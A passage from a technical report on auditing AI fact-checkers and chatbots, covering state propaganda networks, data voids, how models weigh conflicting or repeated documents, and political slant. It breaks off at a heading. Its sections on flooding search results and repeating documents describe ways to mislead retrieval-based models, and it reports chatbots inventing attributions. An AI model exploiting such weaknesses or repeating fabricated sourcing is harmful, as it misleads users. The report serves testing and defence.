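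Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids in this way, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on niche topics. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but the effect on a checker may be the same, since a network that republishes everything will sometimes be the only source on a subject.

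According to NPR, Wack also found in an unpublished working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR doesn't say how much each condition contributes.

Some gaps in coverage exist only for AI systems. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, cites an estimate by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. State outlets rarely charge or block anyone. A chatbot can therefore find very little good coverage of a subject that newspaper subscribers can read about in depth, even if no propagandist planned the gap.

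The distinction still matters for fixing the problem. Blocking the Pravda sites would help if they were the only source of a false claim. But in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, chatbots that had stopped citing those sites still repeated Russian claims and linked to other propaganda outlets instead. Blocking sites also doesn't supply the missing reliable page.

### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries in 2026

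Those audits used models that are now old. Chatbots now search more and decline to answer less often, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links these changes to a rise in false answers that year. A newer test by NPR and NewsGuard gives a better picture of current products. They collected the answers in July 2026, and NPR published the results in August.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access. NPR coded the answers itself, using NewsGuard's fact-checks. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of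 these counted as a complete failure, and one that did only some of them counted as "muddled".

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

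NPR presented this as surprisingly good performance, but it is similar to the 24% error rate Lin and Blachez reported for English questions in the same month, which sounds much worse. The claims and coding differed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but neither result suggests that the problem has gone away.

NPR also searched for the same 30 questions on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant result on the first page uncritically repeated the false claim. By this measure, search engines failed more often than chatbots, and the AI summaries shown above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo failed more often than either. The measure is lenient towards search engines, because one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass. The chatbots' advantage is therefore probably real, at least for users who would have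 read a bad link first.

Of the three summary tools, Google's debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that such queries are rare and unlike normal use. The first objection is partly valid as a criticism of a pass-or-fail score. NPR partly addressed it by separating muddled answers from complete failures, and by counting only complete failures when comparing the answers with search engines. The second objection is a good reason not to conclude that a quarter of everyday answers are wrong, but it matters less for a fact-checking system, whose users will ask mainly about doubtful claims.

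The citations give some support to both explanations. In most cases, AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as ordinary search results did. Claude's failed answers contained such links more often than its successful ones. Those pages may have caused the errors, or a lack of good pages may have caused both the links and the errors.

### Mandarin, English and Taiwan

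Lin and Blachez also sorted their results by topic, which helps separate the effect of language from the effect of coverage. Five of the ten false claims in their study were about Taiwan and five were about the West.

| Share of answers repeating the false claim | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about Taiwan | 38% | 33% |
| Claims about the West | 25% | 15% |

The topic made a bigger difference than the language. Switching the topic from the West to Taiwan added 13 points in Mandarin and 18 in English, while switching the language from English to Mandarin added 5 to 10. Lin and Blachez suggest that the international press reports little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media fill the results. The small number of claims, only five per topic, again limits the findings.

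In one case, the researchers asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was no credible evidence of this, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees, according to Viginum.

Taiwan has a free press that publishes in Mandarin, so a shortage of pages does not fully explain the Mandarin answers. Reliable pages probably existed for at least some of the claims, but they may have ranked below pages from the mainland. For an auditor, a page the search never returns has the same effect as one nobody wrote, but the two problems need different remedies.

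Chatbots don't always cite sources in the language of the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were primarily in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most. Relying on English sources could protect users from local state media, but English pages may report different figures or leave out local details.

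### What citation counts can and cannot measure

Some audits count the sources a chatbot cites instead of scoring its answers. In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. It found that 57% of responses cited "state-aligned" outlets.

That figure depends heavily on Al Jazeera, which appeared 52% of the time. FDD classes it as state-aligned because Qatar's government funds most of it, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar's press isn't free. If both percentages have the same base, only about 5% of responses cited another state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. Readers who consider Al Jazeera more like the BBC, which FDD exempts as editorially independent, will see a much smaller problem in the same data.

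FDD did not test whether the answers were false. It found that they were often more moderate than the articles they cited. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, while the figures in its two sources' headlines were 70% and 81%. FDD treats this as a serious factual divergence. But the 81% figure included land under displacement orders, so the figures may not measure the same thing.

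*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found far fewer bad sources among the roughly 28,700 that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat cited across several topics. Most were highly credible. The researchers identified around 130 disinformation sources on the topic of Russia and Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda sites.

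A question's wording and topic both affect these counts. An October 2025 audit of four chatbots by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that biased questions influenced citations of Russian state sources more in ChatGPT than in the other three. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many such citations as questions about Ukrainian refugees. In FDD's test, by contrast, Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 70% of neutral questions about Gaza and 65% of those slanted towards Israel. An outlet that publishes a lot on a subject may appear however the user phrases the question.

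Counting citations can also miss errors. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims but never linked to a Pravda site, so an audit based only on citations would have found no problems with it.

### Before and after a fact-check appears

If data voids cause errors, filling one should correct some of those errors. Full Fact tested a similar idea by questioning chatbots just before and just after publishing its articles. Many of the false claims were ordinary internet hoaxes with no evident state campaign behind them.

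One claim involved a fake picture of a plane window after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair flight. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called the picture real, then corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Grok also stopped presenting an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as real, and cited Full Fact's article. But on five other claims, at least one model repeated its error after the fact-checks were published. Grok corrected a quotation falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

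The corrections that cite Full Fact are good evidence that a single reliable page can change an answer. The other corrections are harder to interpret, because other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 major errors. OpenAI added that Full Fact had used a developer interface and had linked to social media posts without supplying the images, which is a fair objection to the results on pictures.

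Answers can also change by chance. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and manually scored the answers to 22 of the questions. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated information or changed their answers from one day to the next. Researchers who compare only one answer from before a fact-check with one from after it could mistake such a change for the fact-check's effect.

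### An audit procedure

These audits suggest the following procedure for testing a checker's sources.

1. **Choose matched claims.** NewsGuard, NPR and Alyukov and colleagues tested only false claims. An auditor should pair each false claim with a true one that is equally obscure. To detect directional error, the set also needs false claims that favour the other side, such as invented Ukrainian successes beside invented Russian ones.
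2. **Count the available pages first.** For each claim, search with the engine the checker uses and sort the first 20 relevant results into those that support the claim, those that refute it and those that do neither. Note which reliable pages block AI crawlers. Do this before the test, because a published audit adds pages of its own.
3. **Ask a neutral and a leading question about each claim**, and report the two separately. Malign prompts test whether a chatbot will help to write propaganda, so their results don't belong in the same average.
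4. **Test the product that people will use.** In FDD's neutral questions about Gaza, chatbots cited Turkey's state news agency 14 times through the normal chat window and twice through the developer interface. Location matters too, as Alyukov and colleagues found fewer links to Russian state-controlled sources in Manchester than in Bern. All the runs should fall within a week or two, since FDD took six weeks and the chatbots changed during that time.
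5. **Repeat each question.** Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic lies*, found substantial variation between runs in three chatbots. Later models seem steadier, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still differed from itself in 17% of cases when Alyukov and colleagues checked whether it supported a false claim.
6. **Code the verdict and the citations separately.** The verdict can be "accepts", "rejects", "hedges" or "no answer". For each link, record whether it leads to an outlet on a published list, whether the page supports the claim, and whether the answer relies on the page or warns about it. Two people should code a sample independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. If the status of an outlet is disputed, report the totals with and without it.

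Repeated runs show how steady a chatbot is, but they are a poor substitute for more claims. When a chatbot tends to behave the same way each time, the effective number of independent answers is only:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number of runs per question for each chatbot, and ρ is the correlation between those runs. For the Pravda links found by Alyukov and colleagues, n is 416, m is 8 and ρ works out to about 0.87, so the 416 answers carried roughly as much information as 58 independent ones. With a fixed budget, an auditor would learn more from 50 claims asked three times each than from 15 claims asked ten times.

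An auditor can investigate a wrong answer by changing which pages the chatbot can use and asking again. If the chatbot accepts the claim even with search turned off, it probably learned the claim in training. If it accepts the claim only with search on, the auditor should next block the suspect sites. A change to "not enough evidence" would mean that search had found little else on the claim, while a change to the right verdict would mean that the suspect sites had been displacing good pages. If the chatbot still accepts the claim and cites other outlets, the claim has spread to too many sites for a blocklist to work. In a system with its own document collection, the auditor can also add one reliable page. If the verdict doesn't change even though the model received that page, a shortage of good sources was not the only problem.

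## Testing how the model weighs conflicting evidence

After the search, the final model has a claim, some documents and whatever it learned in training. The documents can contradict what the model learned, or each other. If the model regularly favors the wrong side, the checker will make directional errors even when the search has found good pages.

### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

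Early studies of how models handle passages that contradict their training seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct name with a wrong one. Models still gave the answer from training about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. When one director's name replaces another's, for example, the rest of the passage still fits the original director, which is evidence that the new name is wrong.

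Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, each preceded by one sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many questions were obscure, and without the sentence the models got only 40% to 62% right, so they often didn't know the correct answer. But in a version that reminded the models of their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 still followed the wrong sentence on 98% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Claude on 93%.

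Most of the models were less likely to switch to the wrong answer when they had already answered in an earlier turn of the same conversation, especially on well-known facts. In that setting, GPT-5.5 switched for 95% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71% of the most-viewed.

The instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that eight models given a similar instruction followed the document 95% to 99% of the time.

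Developers often tell a fact-checking model to judge a claim from the evidence alone, to keep the model's stored biases out of the verdict. These results suggest that this instruction also removes most of the model's resistance to false claims on a web page.

Models may also resist conflicting evidence more on facts that change over time or that people dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata measured this by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but most of those questions concerned creative works, whose directors and authors rarely change. If the 2026 paper's finding holds for news, it is a problem for fact-checking, because a model's stored knowledge is most likely to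 be out of date on facts that change.

Models also defer to false documents on specialist questions that they can otherwise answer correctly. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five reliably answered correctly. Another model wrote documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer to each question. In most cases, the tested models adopted the document's answer. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Models resisted most on the benchmark with the most obviously false documents, so an auditor who tests a checker only with blatant falsehoods will overestimate its resistance.

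Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning text, which chat products usually hide, but left it out of their answers. A developer with access to that text could search it for mentions of conflict and send those claims to a person for review.

### Conflicts in fact-checking

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested this conflict on real claims, including some from PolitiFact and Snopes. They first asked seven models for verdicts without evidence, several times per claim. If a model was right, they gave it evidence that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the truth. If it was wrong, they gave it the genuine evidence. This produced two rates:

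- Persistence rate (PR) = right verdicts kept despite false evidence / all right verdicts
- Correction rate (CR) = wrong verdicts fixed by genuine evidence / all wrong verdicts

The two combine into a margin:

margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

The table covers claims on which a model gave the same verdict every time when it had no evidence. The margin is calculated from the rate at which genuine evidence corrects wrong verdicts and the rate at which false evidence overturns right ones. It is negative when the second rate is higher. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

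| Model | Right verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts corrected | Margin | Corrected on new events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | +0.12 | 46.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.00 | 28.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | −0.02 | 27.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | −0.08 | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | −0.20 | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | −0.35 | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | −0.39 | 94.8% |

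Only DeepSeek-V3 has a positive margin. The test may make the others look worse than they are, because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence specifically to contradict the truth, while genuine evidence can be indirect. The claims a model gets wrong from memory are also probably harder to begin with. The differences between models are more reliable than the sign of any one margin.

The last column covers true claims about events after the models' training data ended, so every error is a true claim called false. Sun and colleagues kept only claims that the models had got wrong without evidence. Counting consistent and inconsistent verdicts together, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74% of these claims wrong after reading accurate evidence, while Llama 3 8B got 3% wrong. But Llama also abandoned 70% of its consistently correct verdicts when it read false evidence, so its low error rate on new events may mostly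 show that it accepts what it reads. A checker built on that Gemini model would tend to reject true breaking news, and one built on Llama would tend to repeat whatever claims it found.

Sun and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they asked the model for a verdict several times with the evidence and several times without, and measured how much its probabilities varied in each case. They normally used the verdict based on evidence, but switched to the one from memory if its probabilities were steadier by a set amount. When half of the evidence was false, accuracy was between 57% and 63% for the six models tested, modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. A model can also be consistently wrong, as the table shows.

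### Whether the verdict depends on the cited evidence

A model can reach the right verdict from memory and then cite a page it did not use. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking a model for a verdict and the sentences that support it, deleting those sentences from the document, and asking again. After four rounds of deletion, a model that relies on the document should answer "not enough evidence".

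On the Wikipedia-based FEVER claims, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o mini kept 45% and 22%. The figures for the first deletion are hard to interpret because the document may still contain another sentence that justifies the same verdict. This is less likely after four deletions, so the remaining accuracy probably comes mostly from stored knowledge. On a set of scientific claims, GPT-4o mini kept less than 1% of its accuracy by the end and Llama kept 7%, presumably because the models know less about research papers than about Wikipedia's subjects. An auditor should therefore run the test on the kind of claims the checker will handle.

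Ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER claims and their evidence made the problem worse. Llama's accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, but it kept 89% of that accuracy when the cited evidence was removed. The training set contained no "not enough evidence" claims, so the training did little to teach the model that label.

Deng and colleagues' alternative, called REAL, uses each training claim twice, once with its evidence and usual label, and once with no evidence and the label "not enough evidence". The resulting model kept only 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion and was still about 96% accurate with the evidence in place. It was less accurate on other subjects, however, scoring 75% on climate claims against 84% for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

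The deletion test never gives the model false evidence. A model that scores perfectly on it relies entirely on its documents, which keeps bias from its training data out of the verdict but may leave it unable to reject false claims in them. A builder therefore needs to run both tests.

### When documents contradict each other

Two pages can disagree without either being wrong. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses categories of disagreement from Cattan and colleagues (2025), which include conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information and misinformation. If two pages give different unemployment figures because one is older, the model should use the figure that was current when the claim was made. If good studies disagree, the right verdict may be "conflicting evidence". If one page is false, the model has to judge which page is accurate.

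Models often fail to acknowledge conflicts in the evidence. *ConflictScore* (2026) compares a claim with each document separately and labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, to find claims that some documents support and others contradict. It reports that models often give overconfident answers in these cases, although prompts that ask for balance help. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models and found that they still do not handle such conflicts well, even though their internal activity shows clear signs of the conflict.

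Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined how the relevance and style of a text affect how much it influences a model's answer. The publisher's identity received little attention until Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested its effect in *Whose Facts Win?*. They used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

The test used 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, so that the model could not rely on stored knowledge. For each one, a single detail was changed to an equally plausible value, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, a table gives the date of birth of a small business owner named Sarah Kim as 15 October 1986, and the other table gives it as 14 August 1987. The model was asked for the date and had to answer A or B.

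The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers with typical American names and invented locations, ordinary people, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues measured how much naming the sources changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model with no source information gives answer A a probability of 0.44 and answer B 0.36, with the rest going to other words. If we scale the two probabilities to add up to 1, A has 0.55. If we then attribute A to the civil registry and B to a social media user, and A's scaled probability rises to 0.67, the model's preference for the registry is 0.67 − 0.55 = 0.12.

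Some of the original 0.55 may reflect a tendency to choose the first table, so the researchers also ran every pair in the opposite order. If the registry's table comes second and its answer rises from 0.45 to 0.53, the preference in that order is 0.08, and the average across both orders is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above people and social media users. The combined ranking was government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or changed the answer letters to numbers.

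Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. The circulation effect disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models were not just reacting to large numbers. Details such as a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for this test. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly, the answers matched the models' behaviour in most of the 195 comparisons but significantly contradicted it in 38 (19%).

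The ranking is sensible for a date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record, but less so for a claim about the government's own conduct, where the official source has an interest in the answer. Schuster and colleagues do not argue that models should rank sources this way, and they note that outside interests can capture institutions. They tested only neutral details about fictional entities, so the size of the effect on claims about a real government is unknown. If the effect is similar, it would help state-controlled outlets with official-sounding names.

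### Repetition

In these tests, a government agency gave one answer and social media gave the other. The model's ranking of the sources no longer held when the weaker source's text appeared twice.

| What the model saw besides the government's table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table with both users named as its sources | 6.2 points |
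| The same table twice from the same user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when given two identical tables, whether the tables came from two users or one. They kept the government's answer when both users' names appeared on a single table. A second user adds real support, but made little difference unless the table was repeated. Repeating one user's table had almost as large an effect as adding a second user with a separate table, even though repetition adds no support.

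Flooding can therefore work even on a model that ranks sources sensibly, because a search may return several copies of the same article. Ordinary news causes the same problem when many outlets carry one agency report. The bias was even stronger when neither side had a named source. HerO's verdict prompt leaves out publishers, so similar systems may be especially vulnerable.

Schuster and colleagues prompted the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to be influenced by repetition alone. This weakened the bias but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

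They had more success with fine-tuning, which they tried on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher always saw each conflict without repetition, and the student saw it both with and without:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

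Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term preserves the student's original preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the repeated table.

Training used 12 entities with newspapers and people as sources, while testing used 361 other entities with government agencies and social media users as sources. The results below also cover prompting the model to consider credibility.

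| Gemma 3 4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Change caused by repetition | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Change caused by repetition | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

After training, the effect of repetition was 79.2% smaller in the comparison with no source and 78.3% smaller in the comparison with social media. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government over no source, and its preference for government over social media grew. Repetition had been far stronger than either preference and had reversed both, but after training it was weaker than both. The government's answer should therefore stay ahead on average despite repetition, though by only about two points against social media.

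These tightly controlled experiments leave out much of real fact-checking. The main tests forced a choice between two answers. When the researchers added "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order. The models answered without reasoning step by step, and a model that did reason this way might notice that two tables were identical. Real publishers have reputations that invented ones lack, and real conflicting claims are seldom equally plausible. The copies were also exact, whereas websites often reword the text they take from each other. An auditor can't use these figures to predict the size of repetition bias in an actual fact-checker, so they have to measure it there.

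### Position and length

The order of the documents can also matter. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models the correct evidence for each claim but surrounded it with irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tried the evidence at 11 positions, from the beginning of the input to the end, and used four input lengths, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words).

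Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence came at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, and it tended to fall as inputs got longer. On FEVEROUS, a set of Wikipedia claims, half true and half false, Qwen2.5 7B was 62% accurate with no evidence and 82% accurate with the evidence alone. With the evidence in the middle of the longest input, its accuracy fell to 52%, worse than with no evidence and close to guessing. Qwen3 32B was much steadier and, on average, did better with evidence than without it at every position and length.

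The filler was unrelated to the claims. Real search results are about the same subject and may contradict each other, which is probably harder for a model to handle. But these models are small or old by current standards, and the mostly newer models that Xiao and Yu tested showed almost no order effect when given a small collection all at once.

Systems that pass whole web pages to the final model are likely to be more exposed to position effects than those that pass ten short answers. Position can also push errors in one direction. If a search engine regularly ranks a popular rumour first and its correction fifth, the errors may tend to favour the rumour.

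### Evidence in four languages

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small models from 2024 on 190 claims in each of four languages from the EuroVerdict dataset. The evidence for each claim was a published fact-check from which GPT-4o mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah also machine-translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

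| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Always answering "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% | 95.3% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% | 57.4% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% | 84.7% |
| Greek, translated | 64.2% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% | 90.0% |
| Romanian, translated | 50.5% | 42.6% | 90.0% |

The last column, calculated from the dataset's labels, shows why the accuracy figures need careful interpretation. None of the claims is labelled "supported", and outside German nearly all are "refuted", so accuracy mostly measures how often a model answers "refuted". Each language also has its own set of claims, and some sets may be harder than others.

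The translated rows are better evidence because they use the same claims. Translation raised Llama's accuracy by 39 points for Greek and 33 for Romanian, so language must account for much of its errors on those claims. Qwen gained only 4 and 8 points. The accuracy figures don't show whether the models labeled the false claims they still misjudged "supported" or "not enough evidence", and only "supported" would mislead a user.

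Shah then damaged the evidence in several ways. Altering details in the sentences most relevant to the claim did the most harm, while deleting random sentences or replacing some with unrelated ones did the least. When Shah altered 70% of the affected sentences, Llama's accuracy on the English claims fell from 80% to 17%. A model that follows its evidence faithfully would also fail this test if the altered text no longer contradicted the claim, so part of the drop comes from the reliance on evidence that Deng and colleagues' training encourages.

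Two stronger models also graded the quality of Llama's explanations. The average score from DeepSeek R1 for the English explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, even though accuracy collapsed. Its instructions were to judge how well Llama used the evidence it had, so a well-argued explanation based on a false document could still score highly. A developer who monitors a fact-checker this way could miss most of its errors.

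Shah did not mix languages within one set of documents, so it is still untested whether a model would give an English page more weight than a Greek one that contradicts it.

### The swap, repeat and reorder test

A builder can check for these effects by fixing the documents and changing one thing at a time.

1. **Prepare the claims.** Choose equal numbers of true and false claims from each group to be compared. For each, save one reliable document with the correct answer, one weaker document with the wrong answer, and a few on the same subject that don't settle the matter. Include some invented claims, on which the model can have no stored knowledge.
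2. **Get a baseline.** Turn search off, give the model the saved documents, and ask for a verdict several times in the same neutral words. Note how many verdicts change between identical runs.
3. **Swap the publishers' names** and leave the text alone. If the system doesn't normally show names to the final model, run the test with and without them.
4. **Repeat the weaker document**, first word for word and then in different words. Try the copy under the same publisher's name and under another one.
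5. **Change the order.** Reverse the documents, then move the reliable one to the middle.
6. **Delete the passages the model cited** and ask again.
7. **Record the results**, including the verdict, the cited documents and whether the answer mentioned a conflict. With an open model, record the probability of each label too, because it can move a long way before the verdict changes.

A changed verdict is not always a fault:

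| Change | What should happen | What it suggests if this doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names of two equally reliable publishers | Same verdict | The model favours one of the names |
| Swap the names of a reliable and an unreliable publisher | The verdict may change, or confidence may fall | The model ignores sources or can already tell which text is true |
| Repeat the weaker document | Same verdict | Repetition bias |
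| Change the order | Same verdict | Position bias |
| Delete the cited passages | "Not enough evidence", if no other good evidence remains | The verdict comes from stored knowledge |

Suppose a builder tests 200 claims, and 6 verdicts change between identical runs. Reversing the order of the documents changes 14 verdicts, swapping the names of equally reliable publishers changes 20, and repeating the weaker document changes 56. Subtracting the 6 that would probably have changed anyway leaves effects of 4%, 7% and 25% of claims, so repetition is the most urgent problem.

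The builder should then separate the true claims from the false ones. Repeating the weaker document pushes false claims towards "supported", which raises the miss rate, and true claims towards "refuted", which raises the false-flag rate. If 44 of the 56 changes are on false claims and 12 on true ones, it is much easier to make the checker accept a false claim than reject a true one. Flooding the web with an invented story would then work better than flooding it with denials of a real one.

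## Testing for political slant

Accusations of political slant often fail to distinguish between the opinions a model expresses, the lean of the sites it cites, and the errors it makes on each side's claims. Of these, only unequal errors across the two sides mean that the verdicts themselves are slanted. A model can express support for a higher minimum wage, cite mostly liberal newspapers, and still judge 90% of each party's claims correctly. Another model could refuse to give any political opinion and yet reject one party's true claims twice as often as the other's.

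### Opinions

*IssueBench* (2025) measures the stances models take when users ask for help writing about political issues. On 20 US issues, it compared those stances with the views of Republican and Democratic voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on policy questions. Every model tested leaned towards the Democrats. The paper couldn't determine the cause.

The size of a model's political lean depends on how researchers measure it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared eight leading models with six Swiss parties, using both a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates and yes-or-no referendum questions on which the parties had issued recommendations. The models looked progressive on the questionnaire and more centrist on the referendums.

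Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones, and found that they then also tended to prefer left-leaning political statements. The training examples may have had a political slant, or whatever makes a statement look true to a model may also make left-leaning statements look good. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested reward models from 2024 or earlier on political statements, not finished fact-checkers on factual claims.

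None of this work measured verdicts. To test whether a model's opinions affect its verdicts, an auditor has to measure both in the same model and check whether its errors favour the same side as its opinions.

### The sites that models cite

DeVerna and colleagues examined the links that models gave when they checked about 6,100 PolitiFact claims. Google's Gemini models rarely included links, so the analysis covers two OpenAI models from March 2025, GPT-4o Search and GPT-4o mini Search. Each included at least one link in more than 60% of its fact-checks. In about 45% of fact-checks, the model linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

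The team scored each cited site for reliability and political lean. The reliability scores are NewsGuard's ratings, which journalists assign on a scale from 0 to 100. The political lean scores come from DomainDemo, a dataset based on who shared links to each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. They range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for a site that only Republicans shared.

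The models mostly cited highly reliable sites that Democrats shared more than Republicans did. The most common pair of scores was 100 for reliability and −0.3 for political lean, which are PolitiFact's scores. DeVerna and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded PolitiFact, and they describe it as a strong liberal bias.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) applied the same lean scores to a much broader set of questions. The data came from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025, in which users compared answers from 12 AI search models. Only 9% of the 366,087 citations were to news sites. Yang counted a site as left-leaning if it scored below −0.33 and right-leaning if it scored above 0.33.

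| Company | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |

Nearly all the other news citations were to sites in the centre, a broad category that includes CNN, the New York Times and the Guardian. PolitiFact's score of −0.3 would put it there too. A slightly different cut-off could therefore change the left-leaning share substantially, so an auditor should publish the full range of scores.

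The Spanish newspaper *El País*, the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Russian business news site RBC all count as left-leaning, presumably because the Americans who shared them were mostly Democrats. Together they account for 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 points. Without them, OpenAI's models would still have cited far more left-leaning sites than right-leaning ones.

### Reliability or lean?

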